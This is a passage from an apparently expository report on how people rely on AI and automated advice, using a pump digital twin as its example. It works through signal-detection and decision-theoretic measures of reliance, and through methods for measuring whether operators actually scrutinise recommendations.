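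| Threshold | Criterion | RAIR | RSR | Sum | Expected right decisions, of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 46.9 |
| B's own | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 57.0 |
| Lenient | −1.06 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 1.35 | 62.5 |

The lenient version of B has the lowest sum but makes the most right decisions, more than operator A, who gets 60. So a sum above 1 suggests that someone can discriminate, but a higher sum doesn't always mean better discrimination or better decisions.

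The assumption of equal bell curves is convenient, but nobody has tested it on operators of digital twins. If a twin failed only in heatwaves, an operator who knew this would spot most of its errors easily and miss the rest, a pattern that two smooth curves would describe badly.

### When reliance changes but discrimination doesn't

Extra information on a screen can make people accept more advice without making them better judges of it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians questions about skin diseases. The physicians answered alone, saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited, rated whether each source supported that answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The first two rows below are their results, from which one can calculate the last three:

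| | All cases | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| RSR | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Sum | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Sensitivity | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Criterion | 0.00 | −0.56 | 0.91 |

When a source seemed to support the AI, physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases. When no source did, they did so in 2 of 25. The large change in the criterion shows that they switched much more readily when they saw support, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The sensitivity of 0.99 without support depends heavily on those two cases, so the apparent advantage may be partly luck.

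Among the cases that count towards RAIR and RSR, the physicians judged that the sources supported 71 per cent of the AI's right answers and 48 per cent of its wrong ones. However, they may have rated sources more generously when the AI's answer had already convinced them, so the results don't show that the sources caused them to switch answers. In a digital twin, a trend plot beside the recommendation "replace the bearing now" could seem to support it even when it is wrong.

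*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of supporting information. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The AI was right in 75 per cent of cases whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether to trust it.

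People who could see that the assessments agreed accepted more of the advice, both right and wrong. Seeing a disagreement didn't change people's decisions. Participants had little way of knowing that agreement was uninformative, and with many systems it would be reasonable to take it as a sign that the advice was right. But a digital twin might estimate bearing wear in two ways from the same drifting sensor, so agreement between the estimates would give an operator little reason to be reassured.

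People can also rely less on advice without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice available from an AI that was right in 92.5 per cent of cases. Participants saw the advice automatically in half the trials and only on request in the others, where they asked for it 27 per cent of the time. Having to ask made them less accurate when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was about the same.

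A low rate of accepting wrong advice is hard to interpret on its own. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the general public. The cadets may have been better at spotting errors or just harder to persuade. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how often each group rejected right advice, and the study found no similar improvement in that rate.

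### Acceptance rates over all cases

The surgeons who judged where to cut accepted 76.9 per cent of the correct overlays and 60.6 per cent of the incorrect ones, a sensitivity of about 0.47. These rates cover all cases, whereas B's sensitivity of 1.52 covers only cases of initial disagreement with the recommendation, so the two sensitivities are not comparable. Over all 200 cases, B accepted 93 per cent of the right recommendations and 55 per cent of the wrong ones, a sensitivity of 1.38.

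Someone who ignores the advice can still score above zero on this version of the measure. If an operator made the same first judgements as B but never looked at the twin, their decisions would match 120 of the 180 right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, for a sensitivity of 0.68. The surgeons' 0.47 may therefore reflect what they already knew about anatomy as much as any skill in judging the overlays.

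*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a trial of AI help for lung pathologists, shows how much rates of agreement with wrong advice can exaggerate automation bias. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 93 of these (77.5 per cent). In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 the pathologist had changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

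Researchers can also test whether advice influences people's decisions by hiding it from some of them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who saw an AI's suggestions with doctors whose consultations the AI analysed without showing them the results. Doctors made the same mistake as the AI in 29 of 51 cases (57 per cent) when they could see its wrong suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40 per cent) when they couldn't. The doctors who saw the wrong suggestions would probably have made most of these mistakes anyway, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A plant could make the same comparison by running a new twin for some months before showing operators its advice.

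### How acceptance and accuracy depend on each other

For choices between two options, Schoeffer and colleagues offer a method based on how often the aid is right, how often people accept its advice and how often their final decisions are right. The method doesn't need a record of people's first judgements.

If a person accepts a share *A* of the advice without being able to tell right from wrong, and the aid is right in a share *q* of cases, the expected accuracy is:

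*accuracy = A × q + (1 − A) × (1 − q)*

If a person accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, their accuracy is the proportion of cases in which they accept right advice plus the proportion in which they happen to reject wrong advice. With a twin that is right 90 per cent of the time, every ten extra points of acceptance add eight points of accuracy, even though the person is no better at telling right advice from wrong. This may explain part of the benefit of any training or display that makes operators more willing to follow an accurate twin.

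B accepts 89.5 per cent of the recommendations and is right 88.5 per cent of the time. Someone who accepted the same share at random would be right 81.6 per cent of the time, so B is distinguishing right advice from wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues also show that a person who rejects too much advice cannot be more accurate than the aid, however well they choose what to reject. To beat it, they must accept more than 2*q* − 1 of the advice, which is 80 per cent for a twin that is right 90 per cent of the time. Even after catching every error, an operator who rejected 25 per cent of this twin's advice would wrongly reject at least 15 per cent of it, and so would be right at most 85 per cent of the time.

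The same accuracy can result from opposite behaviour. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, people accept half the advice of an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, and make the right decision in 50 per cent of cases. One change to the display makes them accept only 30 per cent of the advice, all of it correct. Another makes them accept 90 per cent and reject only correct advice. Both changes raise accuracy to 60 per cent. Plant managers who measured only accuracy would consider the two changes equally good, though the second leaves operators accepting all of the twin's wrong advice.

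When Schoeffer and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Liu and colleagues, they found that participants made the right decision 61.5 per cent of the time with advice from an AI that was right about 67 per cent of the time. Their figures imply that participants accepted 85 per cent of the right advice and 87 per cent of the wrong advice.

The researchers also propose a quality score that runs from 0, for the worst accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate, to 1, for the best. They recommend it for comparing studies, but a fair comparison has to account for the score someone would get by chance, which varies with the acceptance rate. If a twin is right 90 per cent of the time, a person who accepts advice at random would score about 0.3 when accepting 70 per cent of it and 0.1 when accepting 90 per cent.

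Luck can also make a person seem to improve on an aid. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, if seven of an aid's ten recommendations are right, someone who accepts seven of the ten at random has an 18 per cent chance of being right more often than the aid. A plant that assessed an operator on the twin's last ten recommendations could easily mistake luck for skill.

### Two kinds of loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an aid from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction resolves a contradiction in earlier research. When people with an aid do worse than the aid alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet many of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which seems to show that they relied on it too much.

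One method compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own judgement and the aid's advice, and picks whichever of the two is more likely to score well. This decision-maker's expected score is called the rational benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the aid or always following the person, whichever is higher. The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the person's judgement with the aid's advice could add.

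In the pump example, always following the twin gives the baseline of 180 right decisions out of 200. If it were always clear from the evidence which was right, the operator or the twin, the benchmark would be 192, since both are wrong in the other eight cases. Combining their judgments could therefore add at most 12 right decisions.

Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the aid exactly as often as the real person did. Reliance loss is how far this constrained score falls short of the benchmark. Discrimination loss is how far the real person falls short of the constrained score. Both are fractions of the possible gain, here 12 decisions:

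| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreements in which the operator follows the twin | 72/72 = 100% | 51/72 = 71% |
| Best possible score at that share | 180 | 183 |
| Actual score | 180 | 177 |
| Reliance loss | (192 − 180)/12 = 1.00 | (192 − 183)/12 = 0.75 |
| Discrimination loss | (180 − 180)/12 = 0 | (183 − 177)/12 = 0.50 |

The ideal decision-maker would follow the twin in 60 of the 72 disagreements (83 per cent), so A relies on it too much and B too little. B loses more by following the twin too rarely than by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it.

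A's discrimination loss is zero because A accepts every recommendation and so never has to choose between cases, not because A is skilled at choosing. The two losses therefore make sense only together. The benchmark of 192 is optimistic, since real evidence would rarely settle every disagreement. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases instead of treating each outcome as perfectly predictable.

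Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of three experiments shows why it matters to separate how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it on the right questions. In one of the experiments, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but followed it more often than was ideal. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't helped because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that the excess reliance accounted for very little of the lost performance and that most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling these people to trust the AI less would have done little good.

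In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their judgements, so the experiment could not show whether people can improve on an AI. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

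### When one error costs more than the other

Suppose that accepting wrong advice costs *W* and rejecting right advice costs *R*. Operator A accepts 20 wrong recommendations and rejects no right ones, while B accepts 11 wrong ones and rejects 12 right ones. B is the better operator when:

*20W > 11W + 12R*

*9W > 12R*

*W/R > 4/3*

B therefore does better than A once accepting wrong advice costs more than one and a third times as much as rejecting right advice.

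Signal detection theory also gives the best threshold for any pair of costs. In B's 72 disagreements, 12 recommendations are wrong and 60 right, so the best criterion is:

*c = ln[(12 × W)/(60 × R)] ÷ d′*

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, this gives the lenient criterion of −1.06. B's criterion of −0.08 would be ideal if accepting wrong advice were about 4.4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. If it is between 4/3 and 4.4 times as harmful, B does better than A but would improve by switching more readily.

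Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using the F-score, a measure from machine learning, to weight the two errors. With equal weights, A scores 0.95 and B 0.94. With a common setting that treats accepting wrong advice as worse, A scores 0.92 and B 0.94. But this setting is a convention, and a plant that knows what its errors cost can use those costs directly.

At the pump, the cost of an error depends on what the twin recommended. Accepting a wrong "keep running" leads to a seized bearing, and so does rejecting a right "replace the bearing now". Suppose a seizure costs ten times as much as an unnecessary replacement, and all of B's 21 rejections concern "keep running". B prevents nine seizures by catching nine errors and makes 12 unnecessary replacements, which cost far less than the seizures would have. If all 21 concern "replace the bearing now", B avoids nine unnecessary replacements but causes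 12 seizures.

With these costs, the operator should reject "keep running" whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in eleven, and reject "replace the bearing now" only when that chance exceeds ten in eleven. A single acceptance rate for both kinds of recommendation would not show whether the operator was more cautious about accepting "keep running" than "replace the bearing now".

### Teams that do worse than the aid alone

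Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) studied how well 160 people recruited online could tell right advice from wrong. Each person decided whether two photographs showed the same face, for 40 pairs alone and then for another 40 with a simulated face-recognition system. The researchers told participants that the system was right 95 per cent of the time, and it was wrong about two of its 40 pairs. Participants were right 82.2 per cent of the time alone and 91.3 per cent with the system, so they would have done better if they had always accepted its answer.

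The averages imply that a typical participant rejected about 1.1 of the system's two wrong answers and about 2.6 of its 38 right ones. Participants therefore accepted roughly 45 per cent of the wrong answers and 93 per cent of the right ones. They could tell the two apart quite well, at least partly through their own skill with faces. They still did worse than the system because it was wrong about only two of the 40 pairs, so even a low rate of mistaken rejections outweighed the errors they caught.

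Participants seem to have expected this, since 79 per cent of them predicted before the second set of pairs that they would do worse than the system. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people may neglect a stated probability when they judge a single case. Participants may also have felt that their job was to judge the faces themselves, because copying the system's answer would not require a person.

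Some people improved on the system. Of the 160 participants, 22 made one mistake and 15 made none. If everyone had been as good as the average participant, luck would have produced only about three perfect scores. Those who matched or beat the system had been better at the task when working alone (85.7 per cent against 79.2). This suggests that a plant would gain more from human review by choosing skilled reviewers, although judging faces is very different from judging bearings.

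*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to an operator's. On a simplified radar screen, 126 people moved their own ship and watched how six others reacted, to identify which was hunting or shadowing it. Random movements made the pattern hard to see, and people in earlier studies had been right only about half the time. An aid that highlighted the most likely suspect made participants faster and more accurate, but they still didn't make the best use of it. Patton and colleagues say that people with an aid usually perform better than one of the two, person or aid, would alone, and worse than the other.

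Professionals show a similar pattern. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists reading breast scans were right in 64 per cent of decisions, compared with 73 per cent for the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were wrong 70 per cent of the time. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found that clinicians who first disagreed with an AI's diagnosis and then rejected it were right in only 33 of 104 cases. The AI was not necessarily right in the other 71, because there were several possible diagnoses and both the clinician and the AI could be wrong.

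### When to follow the aid every time

If the two errors are equally harmful, always following the aid is the best policy unless a person can identify cases in which it is more likely to be wrong than right. A slight ability to tell right advice from wrong is not enough. In the pump example, the twin is right in 60 of the 72 disagreements, so the odds are five to one in its favour before the operator considers any other evidence. To justify rejecting its advice, the operator needs evidence at least five times as likely to appear when the twin is wrong as when it is right. Slightly odd vibration probably wouldn't meet that threshold, but an inspection that found an undamaged bearing would.

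Always following a twin works well only while the twin stays accurate, and an operator who no longer judges the advice may not notice when it becomes less reliable. Operators who always follow the twin may also forget how to diagnose a bearing themselves. Patton and colleagues mention this risk but add that an aid could instead free people's attention for learning the task.

Carragher and colleagues object that always accepting an aid's answer makes the person's role redundant. This is a good reason not to call that person a safeguard, but it doesn't show that always accepting the answer leads to worse decisions. A plant might reasonably have operators follow the twin whenever the pump is within the range for which engineers have validated the twin, and use the time saved to check whether the pump is still within that range.

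## Scrutiny, and how to tell whether it took place

Scrutinising advice means examining evidence that could show it to be wrong before acting on it. When the pump's twin is right, an operator who scrutinises its advice reaches the same decision as one who follows it blindly. A plant's usual records contain the advice, the decision and sometimes the result, but not what the operator looked at before deciding.

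### Four cases

Suppose the twin recommends "keep running" to four operators on four different nights:

| What the operator does | The advice | What happens | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it without looking at anything | Right | The bearing lasts | No |
| Opens the vibration data, listens to the pump, then accepts it | Right | The bearing lasts | Yes |
| Replaces the bearing anyway because a crew happens to be free | Wrong | The new bearing prevents a failure | No |
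| Opens the vibration data, listens to the pump, then accepts it | Wrong | The bearing fails | Yes |

In the last case, the sensor has drifted and the damage is still too slight to hear, so a real check finds nothing. A manager who judged by results would praise the operator with the free crew and blame the one whose bearing failed, even though the latter did exactly what the operator in the second row did.

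Counting acceptances is also a poor way to tell whether people scrutinized recommendations. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the right ones. The study suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify independently. Of these reasons, only saving effort clearly points to a lack of scrutiny.

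RAIR and RSR compare a person's judgements before and after the advice, but they don't show how the person reached either one. A long series of cases is more informative, because someone who accepts right advice much more often than wrong advice over hundreds of cases must be using some information to tell them apart. That information could still be general knowledge, such as that the twin tends to be wrong in heatwaves, rather than anything the operator looked up about this bearing. An operator who can't tell right advice from wrong may still be checking it carefully, but against data from a faulty sensor.

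Most of a good twin's cases can't reveal whether an operator is judging the advice or copying it. A model by Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explains why. They design tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, and assume that a candidate who can't do the human part of a task will simply send in the AI's own answer:

*chance of success = c + (1 − c) × F*

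Here *F* is the chance that the candidate can do the human part, and *c* is the chance that the AI's answer would pass unaided. If a twin always gives the same advice for the same data, *c* is either 1 or 0 in any one case. The chance of success is then 1 when the advice is right, whatever the operator's ability, and *F* when it is wrong. In the earlier example with 200 recommendations, only the 20 wrong ones would distinguish a skilled operator from one who copies the advice. The model leaves out wrongful rejections of good advice, which do reveal something about an operator's judgement in the other 180 cases.

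### What process measures record

Because results show so little about scrutiny, researchers also record what people do before they decide, though each of the usual measures can be misleading. Peh and colleagues note that the actions logged in earlier computer-based tests were informative but needed to be validated.

The simplest measure is whether a person made any check at all. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, people read chest X-rays with advice from an AI. A trial counted as checked if the person zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened a card of evidence at least once, so one quick zoom counted as much as a thorough inspection. According to the study, only one group had the card, which gave that group an extra way to count as having checked. By this measure, a pump operator who opened the trend screen in passing would look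 as careful as one who studied it.

A stricter measure is the share of the necessary data that a person opens before acting. The result depends on which data count as necessary. In the first spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful for checking a diagnosis, but kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the strictly necessary ones. Counting all the useful readings suggests that the students grew complacent, while counting only the strictly necessary ones suggests that they learned to check efficiently.

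An average can also obscure which checks people skip. The students completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks when two readings were enough to test a diagnosis, but 91.1 per cent when they also had to intervene in the system and watch its response. If a twin makes most of its errors on faults that are hard to check, an operator could complete over 90 per cent of the checks and still skip those most likely to reveal an error.

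Clicks can measure scrutiny only if the screen hides the data until somebody asks for them, as the spacecraft simulation did. A control room may display the vibration trend all day, and no software records whether an operator listened to the pump. Eye-tracking can show whether an operator looked at the trend, but not whether the operator took it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the display showing their flight system's mode and still got the mode wrong.

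Decision time is easy to log but hard to interpret. Students whose aid also carried out repairs took an average of 20.9 seconds to order the correct one, compared with about 28 seconds for students with the other two aids, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. The faster group also skipped more of the checks on the hardest faults, so in this experiment their speed partly reflected less checking. In a plant, an operator may decide quickly because they know from experience which reading matters, or slowly because a phone call interrupted them.

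Plants can also ask operators to write down their reasons, but an operator may think of the reason after making the decision or copy it from the twin's explanation. A copied reason, however well written, reflects the quality of the twin. Copied test answers likewise reflect the quality of the AI, so Peh and colleagues measure a candidate's understanding with the AI switched off. A supervisor could similarly blank the screen and ask what the vibration did last week and which reading would have changed the operator's mind. Manzey and colleagues used questions like the first to identify students who had looked at the data without taking them in.

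Override logs have a more basic weakness, which is that they record the recommendations operators reject but don't show whether operators checked the ones they accepted. If overrides fall from ten a month to two, the twin may have improved, the operators may have stopped checking, or the plant may have introduced a long form for every override. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, extra work made crowd workers less willing to reject anything.

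### How to set a standard for checking

Many researchers have worked without the standard for sufficient checking that Moray and Inagaki demanded. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, they have often measured complacency only by whether people missed an error or noticed it too late.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey set such a standard in 2008 by listing the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, the method that Manzey and colleagues later adopted. In their experiment, 24 people supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. Each participant received a score:

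*verification score = required readings opened ÷ required readings*

A score of 0 means that the person didn't try to verify the diagnosis, and 1 means a complete check. Because the list existed before anyone made a decision, the score doesn't depend on whether the diagnosis turned out to be right.

Five of the 24 participants (about 21 per cent) accepted a wrong diagnosis. They had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses fully. Few of the participants who had checked everything made this error, although complete checking didn't rule it out.

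The experiment also compared two kinds of training. One group learned only that the aid could fail, while the other saw it give false diagnoses during practice. The second group later verified diagnoses more thoroughly, although some of its members still skipped checks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings can both be true if training makes skipped checks less common without eliminating them. The whole experiment produced only about five errors, so it had little chance of measuring how much the training reduced errors.

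False diagnoses in training had a narrow effect and did not make people look at the system more often when the aid reported no fault, according to a 2006 report by the same three researchers. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, tested the effect of missed faults in training with 23 engineering students. For one group, the aid failed to announce two of the ten training faults. The other group heard only that it might fail. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

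| | Had experienced missed faults | Had only heard that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

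The students who had experienced missed faults monitored the system more closely, but they verified diagnoses no better than the others. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge an aid's functions separately. If this carries over to the pump, an operator whose twin once failed to raise an alarm may watch the vibration more closely but still accept the twin's repair recommendations unchecked. A plant would have to measure scrutiny separately for alarms and for recommendations.

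This experiment also tested whether checking predicts who will catch an error. Students who rejected the false diagnosis at the end had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, compared with 49 per cent for those who accepted it. This suggests that plant supervisors could identify operators at risk of accepting wrong advice by how much they check correct advice, without waiting for the twin to fail.

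The amount of checking doesn't always predict who will catch an error. The amount of monitoring while the aid was silent did not distinguish the students who noticed the first missed fault from those who didn't. In the first spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened about as much of the necessary data as those who rejected it. Nearly everyone opened nearly all of it, which left little room for a difference. A verification score is probably much more useful for finding people who skip many checks than for ranking those who skip very few.

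### When accepting without a check is reasonable

An operator with five machines to watch has to decide whether each check is worth making. It is worth making when:

*chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss averted > cost of the check*

Suppose the twin is wrong in 2 per cent of its recommendations, a check catches 70 per cent of the errors, and the operator's time for a check costs £50. If accepting a wrong "keep running" would lead to a seized bearing and a loss of £40,000, a check is worth:

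*0.02 × 0.7 × £40,000 = £560*

This is far more than £50, so the operator should check. If a wrong "replace the bearing now" would waste only £2,000 on an unnecessary repair, the check is worth:

*0.02 × 0.7 × £2,000 = £28*

Accepting the advice unchecked is reasonable here, even though some of the repairs will turn out to be unnecessary. The two values are equal at a loss of about £3,570. An operator who skips the check is complacent if the loss is higher than this, and is saving time sensibly if it is lower.

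The rule assumes that a check never does harm, but an operator may hear an odd noise from a sound pump and reject good advice. If this happened in 5 per cent of the cases where "keep running" was right, and each needless repair cost £2,000, the average loss would be 0.98 × 0.05 × £2,000, or £98. The check would still be worth £462 when a seizure was at stake. A check that doesn't distinguish right advice from wrong is worth nothing. Mullin and Cohen (2013) show that people who have no better check should either routinely follow the aid or routinely ignore it.

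A second check is worth less than the first because it can catch only what the first one missed. After a clean first check, the chance that the advice is wrong falls from 2 per cent to about 0.6. If the second check is independent and just as good, it is worth about £170, which still justifies spending £50. If both checks use the same sensor, the second may be worth almost nothing. Operators who open three screens fed by one sensor will look more thorough in the log than those who open one screen and walk to the pump, although those who walk to the pump check more of what could be wrong.

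The hardest number to find is the chance of error. Operators estimate it partly from checks, so if they all stop checking repairs because the twin is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, nobody will notice when the figure reaches 5 per cent. At that rate, a check on the £2,000 repair would be worth £70 and operators should resume checking. They can guard against this by checking a random one in ten of the recommendations that wouldn't otherwise be worth checking. This costs an average of £5 per recommendation and keeps the estimate up to date.

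People can also check too much, so a high rate of checking is not good in itself. *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions* (2024) cites several experiments in which people gathered information thoroughly even when it was costly and they could gain very little from it.

For the same reason, an overall rate of checking is hard to interpret. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of clinicians who draft medical records with generative AI, found that they reviewed an average of 70 per cent of the AI's text line by line, although most had seen it make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the AI more checked less completely. The survey notes that it can't distinguish complacency from the sensible habit, among experienced users, of checking error-prone passages and skimming the rest. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know which passages the clinicians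 skipped. At the pump, they would need to know whether operators check "keep running" much more often than "replace the bearing now". An operator who checks half of each can have the same overall rate as one who checks every "keep running" and no repairs, but directs the effort badly.

### Measuring scrutiny in a working plant

In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and can supply as much of it as they need, but a plant with a good twin has few wrong recommendations to learn from. Operator B's RSR of 75 per cent, for example, comes from 9 cases out of 12. A common method of calculating a 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of about 47 to 91 per cent, and the exact binomial method, which Peh and colleagues use for their own tests, gives 43 to 95 per cent. Both ranges include 50 per cent, so B may be excellent at resisting bad advice or no better than chance.

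Those 12 cases came from 200 recommendations, or almost four years' worth at one a week. To narrow the range to about 10 points either side of 75 per cent, the plant would need about 72 such cases, which would take about 1,200 recommendations over 23 years. Engineers would have updated the twin many times by then, so the early cases would describe a different system. Pooling cases from several operators is quicker, but the result describes the group and may hide one operator who accepts every recommendation.

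The plant also seldom learns whether a replaced bearing would have failed, and leaving out these unknown cases can make operators look much better at catching the twin's errors than they are. Suppose the twin recommends ten unnecessary replacements, and the operator accepts eight and rejects two. The two bearings left in place last until the shutdown, so the plant learns that the twin was wrong about them, but it never learns that the eight replacements were unnecessary. Its records contain two wrong recommendations to replace a bearing, both rejected, so the operator appears to catch 100 per cent of such errors when the true figure is 20 per cent.

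The remedy is to take apart a sample of the old bearings. The sample has to be random, because crews would otherwise tend to open the bearings that already looked suspicious. Even then, an expert can only estimate the answer, and should do so without knowing what the twin recommended.

Planted faults can avoid both problems. The plant can replay recorded data in a simulator, have the simulated twin give wrong advice in some cases, and see what operators do. Trainers then control how often the advice is wrong, and they know the right answer every time. Peh and colleagues similarly pick test questions that the AI is likely to fail by itself. In their grading tests, only one in 155 plain copies of the AI's answer reached the passing standard.

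They also warn that a test has to defeat the most effective low-effort strategy, not just the most obvious one. In a simulator where most of the advice is wrong, that strategy is to reject everything, as in the air-separation exercise. Trainers should therefore include plenty of correct advice and score responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

Operators may still recognise a planted fault as a test. People expect trouble in a simulator, so they may check advice there that they would accept without checking on a quiet night shift. Manzey and colleagues reduced this problem in their second experiment by telling all participants that it would last for five half-hour blocks, although some sessions ended after one. Participants therefore could not guess that the final failure was coming.

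Even a well-hidden fault surprises people only once. Among the students who had only been told that the aid might miss faults, 80 per cent overlooked the first fault it missed and 22 per cent overlooked the second. The groups had only about ten people each, but the drop is large. An operator's response to the first planted fault therefore comes closest to ordinary behaviour, while later responses show what operators do when they are on their guard. A plant with 20 operators would get 20 such first responses, enough for a rough estimate for the group but only one case per person. Planting wrong advice about the real pump would be more realistic, but it could cause the failure the twin is meant to prevent.

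### The smallest useful set of measures

Three measures together can separate appropriate reliance from acceptance without scrutiny. The plant can collect the first two during normal work, whether the twin is right or wrong:

- **Required checks.** For recommendations where a check is worth its cost, the share of the necessary evidence that the operator examined before acting. The list should include at least one source that doesn't depend on the twin's sensors, and operators need a quick way to record checks made away from the screen.
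- **Recall.** For a random few of those recommendations, what the operator can report about the evidence with the screen off.
- **Acceptance of right and wrong advice, counted separately.** These figures come from the simulator, starting with each operator's first surprise, and from real cases where waiting or taking a bearing apart has revealed the answer.

If checks were the only measure, an operator who opened everything and took in nothing would get a perfect score. Adding a recall test would identify that operator, but not one who understands the evidence and defers to the twin anyway. Acceptance rates identify both, but don't show why they accept the twin's recommendations. Trust ratings, decision times and counts of overrides may help to explain a surprising result, but they can't replace checks, recall or acceptance rates.

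Managers who worry about lost skills could add a test of how well operators diagnose bearings without the twin. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes repeating such "AI-off" tests and dividing the change in performance by the time between them. An operator whose unaided accuracy fell from 66 to 60 per cent in two years would be losing three percentage points a year. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a computer simulation with artificial agents.

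No experiment has tested the three measures as a set on operators of digital twins, but the results so far suggest how to read the main combinations:

| Required checks | Recall | Acceptance of wrong advice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | Good | Much lower than of right advice | Appropriate reliance based on scrutiny |
| Made | Good | About the same as of right advice | The evidence can't expose the twin's errors, or the operator defers to the twin regardless |
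| Made | Poor | About the same as of right advice | The operator looks at the evidence without taking it in |
| Skipped | Nothing to recall | Much lower than of right advice | The operator knows from experience when the twin tends to be wrong |
| Skipped | Nothing to recall | About the same as of right advice | Acceptance without scrutiny |

An operator who skips a £50 check when a £40,000 failure is at stake belongs in the bottom row, even if the twin's recommendations have been correct all year. Skipping the same check on a £2,000 repair doesn't put an operator there, because the check isn't required for that repair.

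## What helps operators rely on the right advice

When operators accept a digital twin's advice without checking it, the plant can change what the screen shows, when the advice appears, how operators train or what they are responsible for. Researchers have tested all of these measures, mostly on students and online volunteers using simulated aids. Some measures help people tell right advice from wrong, while others only make people more or less willing to follow all advice.

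### Explanations

An explanation gives the reason for a recommendation, which in theory lets an operator reject advice that rests on a bad reason. The pump's twin might advise replacing the bearing "because vibration at the bearing's own frequency has doubled in ten days". In 2021, however, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, and did not help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

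In five later studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze. Finding a route through a large maze takes much longer than following one that someone else has drawn.

By this reasoning, an explanation that names the vibration frequency and shows the trend could help the pump's operator, because the operator can check it in seconds. An explanation that the wear model gives vibration a weight of 60 per cent probably wouldn't help, because the operator would have to redo the calculation to test it. Even the first explanation wouldn't protect the operator if a faulty sensor produced the trend.

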